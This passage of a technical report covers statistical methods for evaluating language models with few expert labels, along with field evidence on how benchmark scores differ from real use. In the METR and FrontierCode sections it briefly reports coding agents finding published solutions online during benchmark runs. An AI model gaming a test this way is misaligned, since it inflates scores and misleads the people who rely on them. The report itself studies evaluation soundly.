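A judge only has to recognise errors in summaries, not write good summaries itself. If 80% of the summaries are correct and the judge's grades match the experts' on 90%, it can save 44% of the labels if all its mistakes are passing wrong summaries, or 58% if they are all rejecting correct ones. The more accurate the model, the higher the agreement needed for the same saving. If 95% of the summaries are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but saves no labels. Since a high agreement rate may say little about a judge's usefulness, an insurer should ask for the judge's correlation with expert grades on the insurer's own kind of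 work.

Using the judge's grades without correction is riskier still. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Two models are right on all of those plus some others, for totals of 85% and 95%. The first model disagrees with the judge on 5% of the questions and the second on 15%, so the judge scores them at 95% and 85% and ranks the worse model higher. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model with 79% accuracy on MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that test, the ranking changed considerably.

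They also measured the savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Using a judge rarely saved more than half the labels, and only when one of the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. The savings were usually below the theoretical limit.

### Giving up the guarantee of no bias

The limit applies only to unbiased methods. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that is not guaranteed to be unbiased. It evaluates classifiers, which are models that sort items into fixed categories and give a probability for each category. The method estimates which combinations of probabilities several classifiers tend to give to items in each category. It uses these patterns to estimate how likely each unlabeled item is to belong to each category, then scores the classifiers against those estimates.

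The experiments used hospital records, online comments, other texts and molecules, with 20, 50 or 100 labels and 1,000 unlabeled items. The method's errors were 5.1 times smaller than with labels alone and 2.4 times smaller than with the next best method. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, using labels alone would take 26 times as many labels to match the method. The comparison includes performance measures besides accuracy, so the figure may not hold for accuracy alone.

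This method could suit an insurer that has several models for accepting or rejecting claims. It doesn't apply directly to summaries, which have no fixed categories. Errors that the models share can also make its estimates wrong, as with estimates from disagreement, and 20 labels may include no claim under a policy clause that all the models misread. PPI estimates from 20 labels would be noisy but right on average.

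### The first broad test of shrinkage on language models

PPI uses only labels from the target task, while shrinkage also uses labels from other tasks. Fogliato and colleagues appear to have run the first broad test of shrinkage on language models. They tested four small models on 12 collections of multiple-choice questions, divided into groups by topic or task, and on three collections that required written answers. Each collection had from 40 to more than 200 groups.

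They drew 1,000 samples from each collection, with about ten questions from the smaller groups and more from the larger ones. They compared direct estimates, predictions from a regression fitted to all the groups, and a weighted average of the two, as in Fay and Herriot's model.

On the multiple-choice collections, the weighted average had a mean squared error about 30% lower than that of the direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression. Reducing squared error by 30% makes the typical error only 16% smaller, and collecting 43% more labels would give about the same improvement. The regression tended to do better than the direct estimates in groups with 15 questions or fewer, and worse in larger groups. The weighted average was usually close in accuracy to the better of the two.

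The 95% intervals from the weighted average were about 20% narrower than those from the direct estimates. But their coverage was mostly above 90% rather than the intended 95%, which the direct intervals reached. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect lower coverage, since an ordinary 90% interval is 16% narrower than a 95% one. For an insurer that needs true 95% coverage, the weighted average may narrow the interval by less than 20%.

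Shrinkage did worse than the direct estimates on one collection, the written answers from BIG-bench (a large set of varied tasks). The typical error was 3.2 points for the direct estimates, 14 for the regression and 4.0 for the weighted average of the two. Most groups in BIG-bench are large, so the direct estimates were already precise, and averaging them with the much less accurate regression added error.

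With the right weights, combining the direct estimate with the regression's prediction should not have increased the error. If their errors were unrelated and every group had the same weights, the regression should have received about 5% of the weight. A weight of about 23% would produce the error that Fogliato and colleagues observed. They had to estimate the weights from the samples, as an insurer would, so shrinkage can increase the error when the direct estimate is already good and the prediction is bad.

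The regression's most useful inputs were which model had produced the answers and how confident that model was. For any one model, the regression predicted similar accuracy on every task, so shrinkage mostly pulled the estimates towards that model's overall accuracy.

### One model, 34 tasks and 932 labels

Kawano and colleagues combined shrinkage with PPI. They used Open LLM Leaderboard results for phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft, on 9,324 questions from five benchmarks. The questions covered 34 types of task, with 146 to 670 questions per type. In each of 100 samples, they revealed a tenth of the results, which gave them 932 labels, or about 27 per task.

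The experiments tested three *auxiliaries*, meaning information readily available for every question. The first two each recorded whether one earlier model had answered the question correctly. One of these models was a mathematics specialist and the other a small general model, and their results had correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 with phi-4's. The third auxiliary was item difficulty, measured as the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered the question correctly, and its correlation was 0.61. None of the earlier models was phi-4 or a version of it.

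The table gives the typical error in percentage points. In the last three rows, the method shrinks each task's estimate towards a prediction based on the auxiliary's average for that task.

| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Untuned PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Shrinkage of the direct estimates | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
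| Shrinkage of the tuned PPI estimates | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, also using the grouping into benchmarks | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With either of the weak auxiliaries, untuned PPI increased the error by more than a quarter. The best λ was only about one third, so giving the predictions full weight added more noise than it removed. Tuning λ prevented this increase, but the error was barely lower than with the labels alone.

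The best method reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 points. Direct estimates needed twice as many labels to get to 5.5. Kawano and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to find where the gain came from:

| Method with item difficulty | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 |
| Shrinkage towards the average of all tasks | 8.0 |
| Tuned PPI before the shrinkage | 7.2 |
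| Shrinkage towards a prediction from each task's average difficulty | 6.1 |
| Grouping into benchmarks | 5.9 |

Pooling the tasks without other information improved the estimates only about as much as one more label per task would, as shrinkage theory predicts when tasks differ a lot. Item difficulty accounts for most of the overall improvement, partly by correcting for samples that happen to be easier or harder than the task as a whole and partly by predicting which tasks are hard.

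The two earlier models had almost the same correlation with phi-4 on single questions, but the general model's average on each task predicted phi-4's accuracy on that task much better. The specialist model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading. Grouping tasks by benchmark corrected much of this, because the specialist's errors were similar within each benchmark. Kawano and colleagues expect that two AI judges with equal accuracy on single items may also differ in how well they predict which tasks are hard.

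A correlation of 0.61 would normally reduce PPI's typical error by 21%, but tuned PPI reduced it by only about 10%, probably because some of the correlation comes from differences between tasks. Difficulty may predict that phi-4 does worse on hard mathematics than on easy reading without predicting very well which mathematics problems it will fail. Only the correlation *within* a task helps PPI on that task, so an insurer should measure a judge's correlation using only the insurer's own claims.

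Coverage was better than in Fogliato and colleagues' test, averaging between 93% and 95% for every method, and shrinkage made the intervals narrower. But an average over 34 tasks can hide poor coverage on one task, since 33 tasks with 95% coverage and one with 60% would still average 94%. Kawano and colleagues also left a task out of the comparison for any sample in which all of its labels agreed, which excludes cases like that of an insurer with five correct summaries out of five.

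The best method's advantage over direct estimates shrank as the number of labels grew. Its typical error was 27% lower with a tenth of the results revealed, 21% lower with a fifth and 18% lower with three tenths.

Obtaining the auxiliary is the hard part for the insurer, because no one has run 2,200 earlier models on its claims. If it has old grades from three models, the share that got a claim right can take only four values, so it is a much cruder measure of difficulty. An AI judge is more practical, and Kawano and colleagues tested one in a separate study of user ratings. Their method can also give an estimate for a task with no labels, but they say it is still an open question when such estimates are reliable.

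### When learning from other tasks helps

Expert grades on other tasks can also help interpret a judge's scores. Suppose the insurer has 20 expert grades on claim summaries and several hundred on letters, reports and other documents, and the same judge has scored all of these texts. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows when the grades on the other documents can make the estimate for claim summaries more precise.

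Using the other tasks to correct a judge that scores too high or too low overall doesn't change the estimate, because, as with AIPW, shifting every prediction by the same amount has no effect on it. For example, if the judge scores letters and reports 8 points too high, the insurer could subtract 8 points from all the judge's scores on claims, but it would get the same estimate.

The insurer could also halve the range of the judge's scores if they overstate the differences between documents. Tuning already corrects for this, because halving every score doubles the best λ. More generally, replacing f with a + bf doesn't change its squared correlation with the labels unless b is zero, so the factor 1 − ρ² stays the same. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore conclude that rescaling the scores with information from other tasks can't improve on well-tuned PPI in large samples.

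A curve that converts the judge's scores into acceptance rates can reduce the variance further. Suppose the judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the experts accept 20% of the summaries with a score of 1 and 90% of those with a score of 2 or 3. The original scores reduce the variance by 37%, because in tuned PPI, going from 2 to 3 counts as much as going from 1 to 2. Replacing the scores with their acceptance rates (0.2, 0.9 and 0.9) raises the reduction to 49%. The insurer could learn this curve from its other documents, since 20 labels are too few to estimate it well.

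This does not help when the judge only passes or rejects, because a straight line can always join two points. An insurer that hopes to learn from its other tasks should have the judge score on a finer scale.

Emmenegger and colleagues' method learns the curve from all the other tasks, requiring only that it never slopes downwards. It then applies the curve to the target task's scores and corrects the result with that task's own labels. If the target task is unlike the others, shrinkage would pull the estimate towards the wrong value. With this method, the curve's predictions get worse, but the target task's labels still correct their average error, so the estimate only becomes less precise.

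They used the method to study whether language models changed their answers to election questions when users mentioned their race or party. Each of the 72 tasks compared a model's answers to 186 questions under two versions of the prompt. People rated how similar the two answers to a question were in meaning, and the average of about five ratings was the label. Labeling 40 pairs per task took 14,400 ratings from 5,760 people. GPT-5-mini predicted the similarity of every pair.

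Learning the curve from the other tasks gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. But people had rated at most 40 of the 186 pairs in each task, so the researchers didn't know the true averages and couldn't check the intervals' coverage. To check it, they ran a second experiment that treated GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and used GPT-4o-mini for the predictions. The curve learned from other tasks also gave the lowest errors and the narrowest intervals in that experiment.

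In the second experiment, the intervals from every tuned method covered the truth too rarely when there were few labels, because the methods used the same labels to choose λ and to measure the remaining error. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and barely changed the error when the curve was good. Kawano and colleagues avoided much of this problem by estimating one λ from all 932 labels. So rescaling with other tasks' data can make tuning more stable when each task has few labels, although it can't lower the best possible variance.

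In simulations with artificial tasks, the curve learned from the other tasks worked well with very few labels when all the curves had nearly the same shape. When some curves rose steeply at the start and others stayed flat until near the end, their average fitted none of them well, and methods that relied more on the target task's labels did better as those labels accumulated. Emmenegger and colleagues' second method, which mixes a local curve with the general one, did best when the tasks differed only mildly, but it needs more local labels.

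### Predictions from elsewhere need local labels

The predictions in PPI can come from a judge built for other work, such as one a vendor trained on another company's documents. The insurer's own labels still correct the judge's average error, so the estimate remains unbiased, but the judge may be less able to tell good summaries from bad ones on these claims. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a judge using the same local labels that later correct its average error.

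If a judge has been adapted on a label, it will look too accurate on that item, and the correction will be too small. To prevent this, Vadlamani and colleagues divide the labels into equal groups, adapt the judge on all but one group, and use the remaining group for the correction. They repeat this for each group and average the estimates. With 50 labels and five groups, the judge is adapted on 40 labels each time, and all 50 are used for the correction.

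Adapting a judge on forty labels may not improve it and could make it worse. The method therefore gives separate weights to the original predictions and to the changes from adaptation, so the changes can get a weight of zero if they don't help. Vadlamani and colleagues prove that with the best weights and enough labels, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone or from tuned PPI. An insurer with 20 labels can't count on this guarantee, because it has to estimate both weights from very little data.

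The labels have to come from the target task. Suppose the insurer in the first example had graded 50 short, easy claims instead of a random sample, and the judge and the experts had passed the same share of them. The correction would be zero, and the estimate would be 86% instead of 78%. Kawano and colleagues point out that PPI does not remove the bias from a badly chosen sample.

Old labels can cause the same error. If the judge was accurate last spring but misses mistakes under a new policy wording, last spring's labels will show no need for a correction, even if the judge has graded every new summary.

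## Systems in use: where test conditions and real work differ

In the sampling experiments, the revealed and hidden results came from the same model, inputs and grading. A firm that uses a model in its work may change all three, and the model's accuracy can then fall below its test score.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | The insurer's files contain scanned letters, while the benchmark used clean text | Testing on the insurer's own files |
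| Human use | A claims handler pastes in half the file, or ignores a correct warning | Changing the software or the training |
| A stricter measure of success | The benchmark checks only the facts, while the insurer needs a summary it can send unedited | Grading by the insurer's own standard |

A single success rate from daily work combines the effects of all these causes. To separate them, researchers have to change one condition and hold the others fixed.

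### Medical advice with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of human use in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

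Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old.

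They also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

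Accuracy fell at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, when a model did mention a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants could have included one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly better, with 39% of the conditions correct.

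The scoring may explain part of the difference between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The participants also weren't ill, so the trial doesn't show how people behave when they are frightened or in pain.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. A model's score on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people using it did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

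The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in either all ten attempts or none.

The simulation was not much better at predicting which scenarios would cause trouble. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 30 points higher on the course of action, real people scored only 6 to 10 points higher. On the conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. An insurer that tests its software with simulated claims handlers could therefore misjudge both the overall success rate and which claims are hard.

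### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In software, researchers can judge the same AI-written code by different measures of success. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In practice, a project's maintainers read each patch before merging it into the project.

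For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They didn't know who had written which patch.

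The agents' patches passed the automated tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human patches, although other reviewers had previously approved all of them. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rate by 0.68, which raises it to about 32%, still 24 points below the test pass rate.

Dividing by 68% is correct if maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches and never accept a bad one. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, which would put the difference between about 17 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A firm whose reviewers are as strict as these maintainers would see the unadjusted acceptance rate of 21%, whatever the reason for the rejections.

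Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, despite passing the tests. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these faults. The agents also had only one attempt each, so the results don't reflect the revisions that human developers usually make after a review.

Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write these tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. Scores on a benchmark with stricter tests could understate how often a model's code is acceptable.

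### Harder inputs or a stricter standard?

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) helps separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of how success is measured. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real problems from two large open-source projects. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per problem. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. The same model succeeded about half the time on METR's usual test tasks that took a person around an hour.

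Moving from test tasks to real problems made little difference that so small a sample could detect, but changing the standard from passing tests to being ready to merge made a large one. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests but still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work each, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation of their own.

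Zero acceptances out of four is weak evidence about the true acceptance rate. In the later study, maintainers accepted roughly 38% of the patches that passed the tests. At that rate, all four patches here would still be rejected about 15% of the time. The earlier study also used METR's own staff as reviewers instead of the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

Access to tools can also raise a test score without raising accuracy on new work, because the agent may find a published solution online that wouldn't exist for a firm's new problem. METR excluded several runs from the 2025 study because the agent had found the human solution online.

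### Newer coding models

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes a coding agent, tested more recent models against maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for grading them. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a merge, such as working correctly or avoiding unnecessary changes to other files. Otherwise, its score is based on the weighted criteria it meets. In version 1.1, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents also get zero if they look up a source that contains the solution.

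In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By subtraction, it scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. A maintainer could merge at least these percentages of its solutions, because an acceptable solution can still lose points for style.

These results can't be compared directly with METR's because the tasks, instructions and graders all differ, but they show that difficulty still matters a great deal under a single strict standard.

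It is also unclear whether test scores and performance in use improve at the same rate. In METR's 2026 data, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR's merge rates cover five models, too few to support the conclusion of a forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, that programming ability had not improved for over a year. The post reanalysed those rates and found that a constant rate fitted them better than a rising line.

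### User ratings as live traffic

Once a model is in use, a firm can grade a random sample of its actual work, which necessarily has the right inputs, users and standard. Kawano and colleagues tested this with PRISM, the collection of rated conversations. They treated its 68,371 responses as the traffic of one service that sends each conversation to one of 21 language models. Grouping the responses by model and by three types of conversation gave 63 groups. They tried to estimate the average user rating in each group, on a scale from 1 to 100, from a random tenth of the ratings (6,837 in total, or about 108 per group).

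An AI judge, GPT-5-nano, predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the ratings of single responses, but 0.93 with the groups' average ratings. The study also used facts that a service would record anyway: the length of the response, whether it was the first in the conversation, and whether the user chose it over the alternatives.

In one sample, the 95% intervals for the sparsest quarter of groups averaged 15 points wide with labels alone. Tuned PPI with all this information reduced the width to 12 points, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 7. Over 100 samples, the typical error fell from 2.5 points to 1.5, below the 1.7 points from labels alone with twice as many ratings. Coverage averaged 94% over all the groups.

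The recorded facts helped more than the judge. With the judge alone, the same method had a typical error of 2.3 points. Users rated the responses they chose 82 on average and the others 54, so a record of their choices carries a lot of information. The insurer may have similar records, such as whether a claims handler kept or rewrote a summary.

A rating measures satisfaction, though, and a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer. The participants in the medical trial were poor at identifying the correct suggestions, so their ratings would have been a doubtful measure of accuracy.

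### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

Kawano and colleagues knew every rating, so they could see which method was best. An insurer has only its sample, and has to use it to decide whether to trust the judge or shrink the estimates.

It could compare each method's estimate M with the direct estimate D, which is unbiased but noisy. If D has variance d, then

mean squared error of M = average of (M − D)² − d + 2 Cov(M, D).

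The subtraction removes the noise in D. The covariance corrects for M and D using the same labels, since M can look accurate by repeating D's errors. If M is the direct estimate, M − D is zero and the covariance is d, so the formula correctly gives an error of d. If M is a prediction that uses no local labels, the covariance is zero and the formula subtracts only the noise.

Kawano and colleagues combined this idea with *cross-validation*. They split each group's labels at random into five parts, fitted each method to four of them, and compared its estimate with the average of the fifth, repeating this for every part. Their score then removes both the extra noise from splitting the sample and the error of the sample as a whole, which all five parts share.

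The correction is large. If ratings in a group have a standard deviation of 27 points, and a fifth of the group's labels is about 22 ratings, the average of those ratings has a standard error of 5.8 points. A method with a true error of 1.5 points will typically differ from that average by about 6 points, so without a correction its error would seem four times as large as it is.

In the experiment, the uncorrected score overstated the chosen method's error by exactly that factor of four. The corrected score was 7% too high on average. Holding back half of the labels for checking overstated the error by a factor of 2.6. Choosing a method by the uncorrected score worked just as well as choosing by the corrected one, because the noise affected all the methods in much the same way. An insurer therefore needs the correction mainly to find out whether its best estimate is good enough to use.

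Even the corrected score can be quite inaccurate in a single sample. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues describe in detail, the corrected estimate of the chosen method's error was 1.1 points, while the true error was 1.5. That estimate was an average over 63 groups, so an estimate for one group would be far noisier. The corrected score also depends on the labels being a random sample.

### Why complaints can't replace a random sample

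When Kawano and colleagues oversampled the PRISM responses that users had rejected, the bias did not shrink as the sample grew. Suppose users chose 40% of the responses, with average ratings of 81.7 for these and 54.1 for the rest. The true overall average is then 65.1. If chosen responses enter the sample at 0.54 times the rate of the others, they make up only 26% of it, and the sample average is about 61.4, which is 3.7 points too low at any sample size. With 100 labels, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either side and will usually still contain the true average. With 10,000 labels, the interval narrows to about 0.6 points either side, so it will almost never contain the true average.

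An AI judge would barely help correct the sample. Its scores differed by only 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while users' ratings differed by 28. The judge therefore can't detect most of what is wrong with the sample, and ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) would remove only about 0.7 of the 3.7 points of error.

Complaint data is harder to correct than this, because nobody knows how likely each summary is to draw a complaint. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 1,000 summaries are wrong, and customers complain about 10% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. The insurer gets 28 complaints, and 20 of them (71%) are about wrong summaries, although only 20% of all summaries are wrong. If complaints double next month, the model may have become worse, or more customers may have learned how to complain. Customers also won't complain about errors they can't recognise.

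Flagged cases and complaints still help identify kinds of error, but estimating how common the errors are requires a sample in which every summary has a known chance of selection.

### Daily sampling at Pinterest

Each item's chance of being sampled must be known, but the chances don't have to be equal. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to posts that break a given rule. Such posts are rare, so an ordinary random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest is more likely to sample a post if it has many views or a high score from a model that predicts violations. It then weights each sampled post to correct for its chance of being selected.

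An insurer could do the same. Suppose an AI judge marks 1,000 of 10,000 summaries as risky, and experts grade a random 100 of these and a random 100 of the other 9,000. They find 50 errors among the risky ones and three among the rest. Each risky summary in the sample stands for ten, and each of the others for 90, so the estimate is 500 + 270 = 770 errors, or 7.7%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 26.5%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of 200 summaries.

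If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate stays right on average but gets noisier. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a severe loss of accuracy in the scores made the intervals 63% wider and caused no detectable bias. Relying too heavily on the scores widened the intervals more. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power before sampling, the intervals became almost three times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few posts had enormous weights.

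Pinterest grades 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each rule, which is possible only because an AI model does the grading. The model's mistakes then affect the result. If the true share of violations is θ, and the model detects a fraction r of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the other posts, it will report

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When violations are rare, false alarms dominate. With θ = 0.1% and f = 0.1%, about half of the reported violations are false. An insurer whose model is wrong on 1% of summaries has the same problem with a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of the correct ones. If the judge catches 90% of the errors, it will report an error rate of 1.9%. Solving the formula for θ gives the correction

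θ = (reported share − f)/(r − f).

METR's division by 0.68 is this correction with f = 0, applied to acceptable patches instead of violations. Pinterest estimates r and f by having people check a random part of each sample. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction only when false alarms make up a noticeable part of that figure.

At Pinterest, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports the case against relying on complaints. Daily changes in that share often came less from sampling error than from unclear rules or shifts in what people post, and extra labels don't fix either problem. Pinterest doesn't publish the actual shares, so outsiders can't check how accurate the estimates are.

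### What field evidence leaves open

None of these studies provides a standard discount that an insurer could apply to a benchmark score. In the medical trial, people using a model achieved at most 36% of the models' own success rate at naming conditions but up to 79% of it at choosing an action, even though the people, models and scenarios were the same. For METR's patches, the adjusted acceptance rate was 57% of the test score.

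Few studies measure the same model both on a benchmark and in use, and their results are published late. Bean and colleagues tested models in 2024 and published the results in February 2026, and the newest model in METR's March 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

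Success rates from daily work also depend on which tasks people choose to give a model. As with OpenAI's agents, a rise after an update may come from people making better choices about what to delegate. Running the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen claims would isolate the change in the model. To measure the effect on people's work, the insurer would have to randomly assign handlers to the two versions, as in the medical trial.

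## How many local tests are needed

There is no standard amount to subtract from a published score to estimate performance on real work, so the insurer has to grade some of its own summaries. The number depends on the decision. Finding out whether accuracy is nearer 70% or 90% takes fewer than a hundred graded summaries, but showing that serious errors are very rare can take thousands.

The insurer first has to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures it can accept. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of incidents. At 20,000 claims a year, a 1% failure rate means 200 bad summaries. In the same study, one model produced incoherent text in 6% of its answers, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14% of the time, so the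 comparison depended on what counted as a failure.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also separates the probability of a failure from its expected severity. An insurer may tolerate clumsy wording in one summary out of ten but not a wrong statement about coverage in one out of a hundred, so each failure rate needs its own calculation.

### Estimating accuracy to within a few points

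A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the insurer wants that distance to be h, then

h = 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n), so n = 1.96² × A(1 − A)/h².

If the accuracy is near 80%, estimating it to within 10 points takes 62 labels, to within 5 points 246, and to within 3 points 683. An insurer with no idea of the accuracy can use A = 0.5, which gives the largest numbers: 97, 385 and 1,068. These numbers assume a random sample from a much larger number of claims.

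### Showing that failures are rare

If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent summaries is (1 − q)^n. The insurer can rule out a rate of q or more, with 95% confidence, once this chance is 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q).

For small q, this is roughly 3/q. If the plan allows for one failure, the chance of seeing at most one has to be 5% or less:

(1 − q)^n + nq(1 − q)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

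| Failure rate to rule out | Labels if none fails | Labels if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Suppose the insurer grades 299 summaries to rule out a 1% failure rate and finds one failure. The results now only rule out rates above about 1.6%. If the insurer then grades another 174 and accepts the model if they are all correct, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing is 7.6%, not 5%. One failure in 473 summaries would have been enough only if the insurer had planned from the start to grade 473 and allow one failure. The insurer has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance or use a stopping rule designed for checking the results more than once.

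Good models often fail these plans too. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 summaries without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is still only 74%.

### Intervals for small samples

The formula for h relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation with 3, 10, 30 and 100 labels, using simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 labels, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same data, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

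Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or an interval from a Beta distribution that starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For an observed success rate y and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(y + z²/2n ± z√(y(1 − y)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, never has less than its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

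| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 correct | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% | 56% to 94% |
| 20 of 20 correct | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |

When all 20 summaries are correct, the normal interval has zero width, as if the insurer had proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval is a good choice for estimating accuracy, but the exact calculation is safer for claiming that failures are rare. With no failures in 299 summaries, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is just under 0.9% by Wilson's method and 1% by the exact calculation.

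### Testing accuracy against a threshold

Suppose the insurer will use the model only if its accuracy is above 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of approving a model that is exactly at 80%, and it wants an 80% chance of approving a model with some higher accuracy A₁. Statisticians call the second figure the *power* of the test. With A₀ for the threshold, the number of labels is about

n = [(1.645√(A₀(1 − A₀)) + 0.842√(A₁(1 − A₁))) / (A₁ − A₀)]².

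| True accuracy | Labels to show it is above 80% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 85% | 368 |
| 82% | 2,408 |

The number of tests grows so quickly because it roughly quadruples each time the model's distance from the threshold halves. An insurer with time to label only 100 cases can show that a very good model passes, but will usually get no clear answer about one slightly better than the threshold.

### Comparing two models

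To choose between two models, the insurer should give both the same claims. Let b be the share of claims that only the new model gets right, and c the share that only the old one gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its variance with n claims is

(b + c − (b − c)²)/n.

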